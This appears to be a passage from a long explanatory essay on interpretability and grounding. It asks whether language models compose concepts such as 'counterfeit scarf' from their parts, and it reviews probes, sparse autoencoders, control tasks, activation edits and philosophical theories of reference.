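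Both figures are rough, because they replace unknown constants with 1. In the team's own simulations, nonlinear recovery needed about twice the formula's value, which would raise 920 to about 1,840 (author's arithmetic). The linear figure has a more serious problem. It comes from a proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) that holds only if the permitted error is larger than √5 × k^1.5 ÷ √m. For a million concepts (m) with 100 present (k), that is about 2.2. The strengths in the proof lie between −1 and 1, so a probe that always answered zero would be within that error. With 100 concepts present and a permitted error of 0.5, the proof would apply only to about 20 million concepts or more (author's arithmetic).

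The bound also concerns a much harder task than most researchers face, because it requires accurate linear readings of every concept in every possible combination. Someone studying counterfeit goods needs to detect only one concept, in passages that people might plausibly write. So the calculation is a reason to expect linear probes to fail on some new combinations, but it doesn't predict failure on any particular one.

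### SAEs compared with sparse coding

An SAE is nonlinear, so it might avoid the probe's problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true directions and strengths. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from one half of the list during fitting, and only with concepts from the other half during the test. A simple classifier then predicted from each method's output whether the strength of concept 1 was above 0.5.

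They compared SAEs with sparse coding, an older method that solves a fresh problem for each activation. It looks for the strengths h that minimise

½ × (distance between y and Wh)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

Like SAE training, this rewards an accurate sum that uses few concepts. The program starts with all strengths at zero. It then adjusts them to reduce the error and shrinks them a little, repeating these two steps a few hundred times. An SAE approximates the answer in one step, using a fixed formula learned from its fitting data.

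Sparse coding with the true directions classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000, so the combinations were recoverable in principle. When sparse coding had to learn the directions, it scored 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

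The SAEs still performed poorly with more data. In a test with 100 concepts, the team measured how closely each method's estimates of concept strength matched the true values, where 1 is a perfect score. Sparse coding with learned directions rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to about 0.98 with 1,000. Two kinds of SAE levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, and a third got worse as the data grew.

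An SAE could fail because of its dictionary of directions or because of the encoder that computes their strengths. To test which was responsible, the team kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with sparse coding. The score stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding with its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. The SAE dictionaries contained wrong directions, and no method of computing strengths can recover "counterfeit" from a dictionary that has no good direction for it.

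The evidence for this diagnosis is strong but not entirely consistent. The Top-K SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, learned good directions when there were 100 concepts and did nearly as well as sparse coding. The main text also describes no meaningful improvement from replacing the encoder, but an appendix reports that this consistently helped somewhat, especially on new combinations. With 5,000 or more concepts, neither method learned good directions. Even the Top-K SAE activated about the right number of latents, but they were the right ones only 3% of the time. Language models presumably have far more concepts than that, so sparse coding is not yet a solution for them either.

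On real models, the team could only test classification of ordinary text, such as news topics and the sentiment of product reviews. The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets.

| Model | Sparse coding | SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six, but its average lead over the probe was only 0.2 points, and it was no larger on Pythia. The SAE for Pythia was fitted on just 50,000 tokens, so it may not show what a good SAE can do. More importantly, these datasets withheld no combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural language. Their evidence that SAEs fail on new combinations therefore comes entirely from artificial data.

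Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Position*, that SAEs are a poor choice when the researcher already knows which concept to detect, and are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. They describe a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 detection tasks, in which classifiers fitted on SAE latents did no better than classifiers fitted on the activations themselves.

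Fitting a probe on varied data can help it recognise new combinations. If the data includes counterfeit and genuine examples of many kinds of goods, no single noun predicts whether an item is counterfeit, so subtracting "scarf" no longer helps the probe.

### Latents for whole combinations

SAEs can also represent a combination with a single latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with just one.

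The training penalty favours the second arrangement. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1 and each is present at strength 1. With a separate latent for each, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points halfway between them produces exactly the same activation at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is about 30% lower (author's arithmetic). The network itself is unchanged and may well still compute colour and shape separately.

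Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of an SAE for GPT-2. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". It split the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. It split the latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

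As a check, the team gave a language model descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations, as expected if the latents of large SAEs are composed of simpler ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The other 45% may be error or information about Einstein that general concepts don't capture.

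A meta-SAE could show whether a "counterfeit scarf" latent consists mainly of "counterfeit" and "scarf", but this wouldn't establish that the model had no examples of counterfeit scarves to learn from. GPT-2 surely read a great deal about Einstein, and a meta-SAE still splits the Einstein latent into component latents.

Levinson tried to prevent such blends from forming. In Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, the main SAE and the meta-SAE learn together, and the main SAE pays a penalty for every direction that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild:

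penalty for one latent = exp(−(rebuilding error)² ÷ σ²)

The penalty falls from near 1 to near 0 as the rebuilding error grows, and the constant σ² sets how quickly it falls. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE, so the meta-SAE is repeatedly updated to fit the main SAE's new directions.

On GPT-2 large, this led to a 7.5% reduction in a measure of how often latents are active together beyond chance. An automated score for how well a description of each latent predicts its behaviour rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but the error in reconstructing activations also rose, by 9.3%. Only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE. In one example, the new method split the ordinary SAE's single latent for "too" into "too hot" and "me too". The distinction is sensible, but both new latents scored lower (0.681 and 0.174) than the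 original (0.727). Results on the larger Gemma 2 9B were similar but preliminary.

Separating the senses of "too" is also a different task from separating "counterfeit scarf" into its parts. Levinson notes that a latent for Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry, even if simpler latents could replace it.

Researchers disagree somewhat on whether larger SAEs inevitably produce more blends. Leask and colleagues found more blends in larger SAEs and doubt that any size gives a complete list of basic concepts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, predict that blends separate again if the SAE is large enough and allowed to use enough latents at once. In their tests, about 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had close matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. For some concepts, a broad latent disappeared as the SAE grew and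 returned at the largest sizes.

The two results may be compatible. Leask's GPT-2 SAEs used between 35 and 44 latents at a time, whatever their size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg let theirs use 32 at the smallest sizes and 128 at the largest. In one test, they raised the limit for the small SAEs to match the large ones, and the broad latent no longer disappeared. So a latent for "blue square" may reflect a tight limit on active latents more than the SAE's size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg worked with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the same pattern may not hold for models that generate text.

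### Does a dedicated latent show that the model met the combination?

A latent for "counterfeit scarf" doesn't necessarily show that the language model met counterfeit scarves often in training. Researchers fit an SAE after the model has finished training, and its latents depend on which activations it sees, and therefore on the text the researchers choose. Leask's team used OpenWebText, and Levinson used FineWeb, a different web collection.

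Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain this with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement from the window every day. If that person could keep only a few words, one might be "sidewalktree", which would reflect the view from the window rather than how trees and pavements are related elsewhere. Under their theory, an SAE similarly learns the most common concepts in its fitting data first, and may merge two concepts that nearly always appear together there.

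They also fitted SAEs of equal size on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions had a close match in the other SAE. This overlap is too large to be an accident of the fitting text, and suggests that many directions reflect the model itself. The difference in text is one likely reason the remaining directions had no close match, though two SAEs fitted on the same text can also differ because they start from different random values.

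Suppose a language model's training data contained nothing about counterfeit scarves. A researcher could write 10,000 passages about them, run the model on these passages, and fit a large SAE on the activations. If the model represents the scarves as "counterfeit" plus "scarf", the sparsity penalty favours merging the two into one latent, which would exist even though the model had trained on no instance. Conversely, a model might have been trained on thousands of customs reports about imitation scarves, but an SAE fitted on text that rarely mentions them would probably have no latent for them.

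To separate the effect of the SAE's fitting text from that of the model's training data, a researcher could use the same fitting text for two models, one trained on the full corpus and the other on a corpus without the combination, as in the deletion experiments. If SAEs for both models develop the latent, the fitting text is enough to explain it. If only the first model's SAEs do, the model's exposure to the combination probably made a difference. Each model would need several SAEs, because SAEs vary randomly from one fit to the next.

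A cheaper test would compare the latent's direction with the directions of its parts:

combination = a × "counterfeit" + b × "scarf" + remainder

If the remainder is close to zero, the latent represents only the two parts together. A large remainder would mean that the model represents something about the combination that neither part supplies, such as the whiteness of a peeled apple. It wouldn't show whether the model learned this from training passages or inferred it while reading the phrase.

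Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing the concepts beforehand. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) describes an SAE whose latents stand for concepts on a list that researchers specify, and reports that it handles new combinations in the text representations of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. If the list contains "counterfeit" and "scarf" but no combinations, the SAE won't have a separate latent for "counterfeit scarf". Researchers also can't use it to discover concepts missing from the list.

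### When the probe does the combining

A successful probe raises a different worry. Suppose a probe for "counterfeit scarf" works well, even on passages unlike those used to fit it. The model may hold "counterfeit" and "scarf" separately and never combine them, while the probe does the combining. This takes very little computation. If each concept has strength 0 or 1 and a linear probe can read both, it can use the score

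"counterfeit" + "scarf" − 1.5

The score is 0.5 when both concepts are present and −0.5 or lower otherwise. Using a linear probe therefore does not answer this objection, although researchers often prefer linear probes because they can compute so little.

The main technique for checking what a probe contributes is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a study of parts of speech, for example, the real task is to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. The control task gives each distinct word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. The labels follow no rule of language, so a probe can only learn them word by word. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises the method, researchers then calculate:

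selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with low selectivity could have memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks when both identified parts of speech with similar accuracy.

The method assumes that the activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which questions this assumption, a probing method scored 74.48% on the random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. One explanation is that activations identify words well. If a label depends only on the word, an activation that identifies the word provides much of the information needed to predict the label.

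*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that doesn't need a control task. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer if the probe is complicated or needs many examples. This is a better way to penalise memorising, but it barely penalises a probe that learns the rule "counterfeit and scarf", because that rule takes very few bits to describe.

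Control tasks have the same weakness when the concept is a combination. If a researcher gives every pairing of ten adjectives and ten nouns a random label, a probe that only adds a score for the adjective to a score for the noun will almost certainly fail, because random labels don't follow that pattern. But the same probe can get "counterfeit scarf" right by adding two scores, so its selectivity would be high even if the model had not combined the two concepts. With only two adjectives and two nouns, the control is too easy, because a linear probe can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible labelings of the four pairs (author's arithmetic).

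A control works best when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early an activation came. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 of their probes at the main layers still beat this control.

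For counterfeit scarves, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels among passages that all mention scarves. A probe that only detected scarves would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. To test whether the probe itself combines the parts, a researcher could add the activation for "counterfeit" from one passage to the activation for "scarf" from another, and fit the same kind of probe on such sums. The model never processed the two words together, so only the probe could be combining them. If this probe works as well as the original, the original probe's success is not evidence that the model combines them.

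Passages that contain the same concepts in different arrangements make a stricter test. A probe that only adds up concepts can't distinguish "a counterfeit scarf in a genuine handbag" from "a genuine scarf in a counterfeit handbag". If a probe does distinguish them, the activation must contain some record of which item is counterfeit. That record could be as simple as the previous word, so the test should also include sentences that separate the adjective from the noun, such as "Customs officers examined the scarf and found it to be counterfeit".

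### Changing the activations

Control tasks cannot show that a model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers test this by changing the activation and observing what the model does. They can add or remove a concept's direction, or replace part of the activation with the corresponding part from another passage. For a composed concept such as "counterfeit scarf", a useful edit is to add the difference between the activations for a counterfeit watch and a genuine watch to the activation for a genuine scarf.

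If the parts of the model's activations combine by simple addition, this change should make the model represent a genuine scarf as a counterfeit one. The researcher can then ask the model whether the scarf would keep a neck warm and whether a shop could legally sell it as the designer's work. If the model now answers as it would for a counterfeit scarf, it can apply "counterfeit" to a new noun without help from a probe. As controls, the researcher should make a change of the same size in a random direction, and another that adds an unrelated adjective such as "woollen".

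Such an edit can succeed for the wrong reason. The change may be large enough to produce activations that never occur in normal use, as Che and Li found for latents that mark unknown names. The difference between the two watches may also include more than "counterfeit", such as a general suspicion of crime. And success shows only that the later layers can use the combination after a researcher has assembled it. To show that the model assembles the combination unaided, a researcher would have to let the model read "counterfeit scarf", remove what the earlier layers have combined, and check whether the answers get worse.

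Removal is harder to interpret than it looks. The usual way to remove a direction v is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

new activation = y − ((v·y) ÷ (v·v)) × v

In the example with three concepts, the activation for a counterfeit scarf is (1/2, −√3/2). Removing the direction of "counterfeit" leaves (0, −√3/2), which the decoder that looks for at most two concepts still reads as "scarf" at strength 1 and "counterfeit" at strength 1/2. The same edit to the activation for a genuine scarf also produces (0, −√3/2), so the decoder wrongly detects "counterfeit" at strength 1/2. The direction of "scarf" points partly away from "counterfeit", and the edit removes that part too (author's arithmetic).

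Removing the first probe's direction would not change the counterfeit scarf's representation, because the scarf scores zero on that probe. A researcher who saw no change in the model's answers might conclude that the model doesn't use "counterfeit" for scarves, when in fact the probe had learned the wrong direction. Interference is much weaker in a real model with thousands of dimensions, but the probe's direction can still be wrong.

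Information can also be present in more than one place. If one direction for "counterfeit" is removed, the model may rely on another direction, on the activation of a different word, or on a later layer that recomputes it. The full title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) states that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". As the main title suggests, researchers can check the removal by fitting a new probe afterwards. If the new probe can still detect "counterfeit", the removal was incomplete, and researchers can conclude little from unchanged answers. Control tasks don't replace this check. When the paper tested probes on tracking whether a count is odd or even, the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate and the control probes stayed at the 50% baseline. This leaves little doubt that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show whether removing one direction would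 remove it.

An intervention alone, even a perfect one, can't distinguish composition from recall. A model that had memorised passages about counterfeit scarves might store them as "counterfeit" plus "scarf" and respond to every edit as expected. The edits are more informative in a model whose training text the researcher can search, or in a pair of models trained with and without the combination. If both models respond alike to the same edit, the model that never read about counterfeit scarves must have learned to use the edited direction from text about other things.

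## Is a composed concept grounded in anything?

A model may compose "counterfeit scarf" correctly and still have nothing that connects "scarf" to actual scarves. That connection is called grounding. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that a composed concept can inherit grounding from its parts. In this section, an observed instance is a passage that names or describes an example of the concept, or a picture of one if the model also takes images.

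### How "zebra" inherits its grounding

Harnad imagined a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, so that each entry leads only to more entries. An adult who already speaks another language might eventually learn it this way, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, but someone with no language never could. Harnad added that even a whole library of Chinese literature wouldn't help the person with no language, and a text-only language model is in much the same position.

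His way out goes through perception:

1. When a person looks at a horse, the senses form something like a copy of its shape. The person can compare two such copies, but can't use them to tell horses from donkeys, because there are too many and they shade into one another.
2. Through practice and correction, the person learns which features separate horses from the things most easily confused with them. These features work as a detector, and the person learns the name "horse" for whatever sets it off.
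3. The person learns "stripes" in the same way.
4. Someone explains that a zebra is a horse with stripes, or "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes".
5. The person sees a zebra for the first time, both detectors respond, and the person can name it.

"Zebra" has inherited its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", although the person had no instance to learn from.

For this to work, each part must connect to its cases by something other than words, either directly or through a chain of definitions that ends in such a connection. Harnad didn't insist that "horse" and "stripes" are basic. The detectors must also work on unfamiliar material. Someone who had learned to spot stripes only on shirts might miss them on an animal's hide.

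The rule for combining the parts matters just as much, because it has to enable someone who can recognise the parts to recognise the whole. "And" nearly does this for zebras. But a scene with a brown horse in front of a striped awning also contains both a horse and stripes, so the person must also understand that the stripes belong on the horse.

"Counterfeit scarf" needs a more complicated rule. A good fake looks like a genuine scarf, so there is no "counterfeit" feature to look for next to the "scarf" feature. A scarf is counterfeit if somebody other than the named designer made it and passed it off as the designer's. A person can still inherit the concept through words such as "made", "name" and "pretend", if those words are grounded. Even then, the person inherits only a way to recognise cases. The definition of a zebra, for example, doesn't reveal emergent properties such as how hard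 zebras are to tame.

### How many words need direct grounding?

If definitions can pass grounding on, only some words need direct contact with the world. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, calculated how many. The team, which included Harnad, treated a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. A very small dictionary shows the idea (author's example):

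| Word | Words in its definition |
|---|---|
| zebra | horse, stripe |
| horse | animal, hoof |
| hoof | foot, horse |
| foot | animal |
| stripe | line |
| line | stripe |
| animal | creature |
| creature | animal |

A reader who knows none of these words can't learn any of them by looking them up, but knowing "animal", "horse" and "stripe" is enough to learn the other five if the reader looks them up in the right order. Those three words are a grounding set, meaning every other word is definable from them. A word is definable from a set if each word in its definition is in the set or is itself definable from it.

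Definitions form circles, as those of "stripe" and "line" do here, and a grounding set must contain at least one word from every circle. This dictionary has three circles that share no words, so a grounding set needs at least three words. The set is not unique, since "creature", "hoof" and "line" would also work.

Vincent-Lamarre's team did the same for four real dictionaries. They removed every word that no definition uses, such as "zebra" above, and repeated this until no more could be removed. They call the remaining words the kernel. They then looked for the smallest grounding set, which lies inside the kernel.

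| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The sets found for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the minimum size, because finding the exact minimum is extremely hard and the computation had already taken several days. In every dictionary, at most about 1.5% of the words could define all the rest (author's arithmetic). Each dictionary has a huge number of smallest sets, so no particular list is essential.

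These figures probably understate what a learner would need. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word and treated each definition as an unordered collection of words, leaving out grammar and small words such as "if" and "his". This makes "a horse with stripes" and "a stripe with horses" the same definition. They say a grounding set would be enough in principle, though not necessarily in practice.

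The dictionary study suggests that a person could understand "counterfeit scarf" without ever having handled a counterfeit, provided a few hundred or a few thousand other words connect to their experience. A text-only model has been trained on the definitions but has no experience to connect to any of the words. The study measures how much direct grounding a language needs, but leaves open whether a model could be grounded some other way.

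### Harnad's answer for language models

Harnad (2024) thinks a concept that ChatGPT composes from words can't be grounded. In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4, he argues that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, the ability to recognise and handle the things its words refer to, and that grounding through words depends on this ability. Its sentences, like those in a book, mean something to readers because readers have the grounding.

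One objection is that people blind from birth know a great deal about colour, which they can only have learned from what others told them, so perhaps a model can also borrow from other people's experience. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, replied that blind people understand those descriptions because enough of their other words rest on what they have touched, heard and done. A text-only model has no such words to start from.

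On this view, a composed concept is ungrounded in the model whether or not the training text contained instances of it. "Counterfeit scarf" lacks grounding for the same reason that "scarf" does. The model could still compose the concept, but only from ungrounded parts. Harnad allows that a robot might have some grounding if it learned by itself to recognise and handle enough things.

### Reference through other people's words

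Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reached a more favourable conclusion. The title adapts Harnad's term, "the symbol grounding problem", to models that compute with vectors. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, which can be illustrated with "scarf":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "scarf" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Scarves in the world |
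| Sensorimotor | The system's own record of how scarves look and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "wool" and "neck" |
| Communicative | What two speakers agree they are talking about |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about scarves |

Only referential grounding connects representations to the world. The other kinds connect representations to one another, which doesn't explain how any representation came to be about scarves. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, although according to the paper's subtitle the problem remains unsolved.

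Harnad would accept that words must be connected to their referents, since his 1990 argument described the link between a horse detector and horses as causal. The disagreement is over whether the system must be able to recognise horses itself or can rely on people who can.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue against requiring sensory experience for grounding. They imagine an implant that records everything a person perceives and does. Scientists fit it to millions of people at birth and train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds of experience. The network's concept of a scarf would include detailed information about how scarves look and feel. But like a text-only model, it would have learned everything from records of other people's contact with scarves. If second-hand contact prevents the text-only model from referring to scarves, it also prevents this network from doing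 so.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives their two conditions for reference:

1. An internal state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected that state because it carried the information.

Text can satisfy the first condition because its writers have encountered scarves. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts are still about uranium because they learned the word from others, who learned it from others. A language model would be one more link in such a chain.

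The second condition makes error possible. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it. A state can be wrong only if it has a function, and on this theory its function comes from its history.

Next-word prediction concerns only text, so Coelho Mollo and Millière base their argument for grounding mainly on later training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model that has learned to predict how people would rank an answer provides the reward. If people rank true answers higher, internal states that help the model give true answers survive training because of how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough for grounding in narrow domains. A model trained to predict legal moves in a board game does better if its internal states track the board. Researchers have found such states and shown that they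 affect the model's moves.

One difficulty is that the people who rank answers rarely check them, so they would reward a widely shared mistake about scarves as if it were true. In those cases, training selects for information about people's opinions. A defender could reply that people's opinions about ordinary objects are mostly right, as are those of the teachers from whom they learn about uranium.

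The conditions may also be too easy to meet. In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune an ordinary industrial controller until its internal states guide successful behaviour. A supporter can accept that the controller represents temperature or pressure in a minimal way, since Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that reference brings understanding or a mind. But then saying that a model refers to scarves claims rather little about the model.

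### Reference without instances

A composed concept with no instances is a hard case for both conditions. If no counterfeit scarf ever influenced the training text, then no causal chain leads from counterfeit scarves to the model, and training can't have selected a state for carrying information about them.

However, both conditions could hold for the parts. Writers dealt with counterfeit watches and with scarves, and training may have selected states for each. The combination is comparable to a honeybee's dance. A bee can direct others to a flower bed that no earlier bee has visited. Evolution selected the system that relates the angle of a dance to a direction of flight, not that particular dance. Similarly, "counterfeit scarf" could refer if training had selected a general way of applying "counterfeit" to nouns because it gave correct results.

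On this theory, reference depends on how the model reached its answer. If the model used such a general method, the theory can explain what the composed concept is about and what would count as getting it wrong. If the model copied an answer about counterfeit watches, it may have no state whose function is to represent counterfeit scarves. The behavioural evidence described earlier is often consistent with both possibilities.

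In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) objects to the view that reference is a single link from a word to a thing. Rhee proposes that people refer using a "referential profile", an organised set of ways to describe a thing, distinguish it from others, draw inferences about it and correct mistakes. Someone who can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and who accepts correction about which country the French city is the capital of, has a good part of the profile for Paris. Two people can share this profile even if their private images of the city are completely different.

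Human language preserves traces of these profiles, and Rhee argues that training turns the traces into stable numerical relations. The result would be a limited and derivative kind of reference, without human perception or understanding. But Rhee holds that a relation must recur often, in varied contexts, before it leaves a durable profile in the model.

By that standard, a model can't have a ready-made profile for counterfeit scarves if no passage mentions them. It would have to assemble one from its profiles for counterfeits and scarves while reading the phrase "counterfeit scarf". That is compatible with Rhee's account, on which context selects and combines profiles. It also suggests that an assembled profile would be weakest at separating the concept from similar ones. For example, nobody in the training text mistakes a counterfeit scarf for a genuine one mislabeled by accident, so nobody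 corrects that mistake either. The model would have to work out the distinction from cases involving other goods.

Rhee's account is the easiest of the three to test because a profile consists largely of abilities. But good use of a word then counts heavily towards reference, and the sceptic's complaint was that a system could use words well and refer to nothing. Rhee answers that human dealings with the world are still the source of reference, so the same abilities in a model trained on random marks would not amount to reference.

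### What text alone supplies

Text preserves a surprising amount of the world's structure, and Coelho Mollo and Millière review several examples. Liétard and colleagues found that language models' representations of cities and countries contain information about the places' coordinates and shared borders, and that larger models did better. Abdou and colleagues found that models' representations of colour words correspond in structure to a standard map of how similar colours look to people. Another team compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images, and could convert one kind of representation into the other with a linear formula. The conversion worked better for larger models.

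Xu, Zhang and colleagues had LLaMA3-70B name everyday objects from descriptions. They also reported that the model's concepts had a human-like structure.

The match is uneven, though. Research published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 compared people's ratings of several thousand words with ratings by language models. The ratings agreed most on properties that don't depend on the senses, less on sensory properties, and least on properties that involve bodily movement. On visual properties, models that were also trained on images gave ratings closer to people's.

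A composed concept tends to inherit these gaps. An experienced customs officer might identify a counterfeit silk scarf by how it slides through the fingers. If text contains little about how silk and polyester feel, a model can't get that information by combining "counterfeit" and "scarf".

### Why resemblance is not reference

Even if a model's concepts are arranged like human ones, they may not refer to the same things, because a structure can match far too many things at once. Suppose a model's states for red, orange and yellow lie in a row, with orange in the middle. The row matches small, medium and large scarves as well as it matches the colours.

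The mathematician Max Newman made the general point in 1928. Take a model with n states and a relation R that holds between some of them, such as "is close to". Pick any n objects at all and pair each with one state. Now define a relation R* on the objects:

x R* y if and only if R holds between the states paired with x and y

The objects now have exactly the same structure as the states, whatever the objects are, so matching structure can't by itself determine what the states are about.

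One can reply that R* is artificial and that only natural relations, such as similarity in colour, should count. This rules out most of the spurious matches, though not the row of scarves. With thousands of words and many relations between them, an accidental match becomes very unlikely. But a match is then evidence that something in the world shaped the model's representations, presumably through the people who wrote the text. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, this causal history, more than the resemblance itself, grounds the representations.

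Agreement with human judgements is no better as a criterion. A printed table of people's ratings agrees with them perfectly but has no concept of a scarf. A colour-blind person rates the similarity of red and green differently from most people but can still talk about red things. So neither the low agreement on sensory and motor properties nor the high agreement on other properties proves whether text-only models refer.

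### Origin, reference and use

Where a concept came from, what it refers to and how the model uses it are separate questions, and their answers can combine in many ways. The examples here are hypothetical, except for the invented chess player.

| Case | Origin | What it refers to | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model memorised a report on counterfeit scarves, but denies that they keep a neck warm | Observed instances | Real scarves, if text can pass on reference | Poor |
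| A model has never read about a lighthouse knitted from counterfeit scarves, and infers that it would sag | Composed from parts | Nothing, since nobody has built one | Good |
| Claude claims that "Michael Batkin" plays chess | Invented | Nobody | Fluent but false |

The lighthouse example shows that a concept can be grounded even if it has no referent. If its parts are grounded, they set a definite condition that something would have to meet to be such a lighthouse, and a person could recognise one on first sight. Having no instances in a training corpus is different from having no referent, because counterfeit scarves exist whether or not anyone wrote about them.

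Researchers can investigate a concept's origin by searching or changing the training data, and they can use questions and interventions to study how a model uses the concept. Reference is harder to check. Two corpora could be identical word for word even if people wrote one and a random process happened to produce the other. Models trained on them in the same way would have the same parameters, activations and answers. According to Rhee, and to Coelho Mollo and Millière, only the model trained on the human-written corpus could refer to scarves, because nothing connects the other corpus to the world.

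No probe, sparse autoencoder or questionnaire could distinguish these two models. Nobody will ever encounter the second one, so a researcher can assume that the text came from people. But the example shows that a causal theory requires some facts from outside the model. Measurements inside the model can establish that a state exists and affects answers, but the claim that the state refers to scarves also depends on the theory and on facts about the text and the training.

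### Changing a part

Some narrower questions can be tested. If a model composes "counterfeit scarf" from its parts, changing its concept of "scarf" should change the composed concept too. A researcher could train the model further on stories about an invented country where people wear scarves around their ankles, then ask it which part of the body a counterfeit scarf from that country keeps warm. The model should answer the ankles, and its answers about counterfeit watches from that country should not change.

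This test works best on combinations that have no instances. Suppose the researcher used zebras and taught the model that horses have horns. A model trained on descriptions of real zebras should still describe them as hornless, because it no longer depends on the definition. Its unchanged answer would not show that it had failed to compose the concept.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues came close to such a test when they moved words between roles inside a model. The board-game experiments also come close. The arrangement of pieces midway through a long game is often new, so a model that tracks the board has to represent combinations that were not in its training data. However, the rules of a game fix what each arrangement means, and "counterfeit" has no such rules.

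Passing the test would show that the composed concept depends on its parts, but not that the concept or its parts are grounded. A dictionary has no contact with necks or ankles, yet replacing "neck" with "ankle" in its entry for "scarf" would change every definition that relies on "scarf".

### Recognising something known only from a description

The other test follows Harnad's example, using a model that accepts both text and images. The researcher makes sure the model has been given a description of some category but no pictures of its members, then checks whether it can pick out a member in an image. Zebras would not work because pictures of them are common, so the researcher would need a new category. The test would also need near misses, which for a striped horse would include a plain horse, a striped cow and a horse beside a striped wall.

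Computer-vision researchers call the general task zero-shot recognition, and they have long built systems that use lists of attributes to identify kinds of animal absent from their training data. These systems closely resemble Harnad's account because they have a trained detector for each attribute and a description that combines them. But their success usually shows that the designers' method of combining attributes works, whereas a language model would have to combine them itself.

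Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study in which Patel and Pavlick used text to imitate the situation. They gave language models the numerical amounts of red, green and blue for a few colour words, then asked for the amounts for other colours. They also gave models small grids made of text characters, with examples of a few directions such as "left" or "north", and tested them on other directions. The largest model, GPT-3, did well on colours and could handle new grids, even after the researchers rotated the directions.

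This is a small example of inherited grounding, since a few fixed words were enough for the model to place the others. The rotated grids are better evidence than the colours. Tables of colour names and codes are common on the web, so GPT-3 might have remembered some of them, but it couldn't have remembered which way "north" would point in a grid the researchers had just rotated. Even so, the model only connected words to other characters and numbers.

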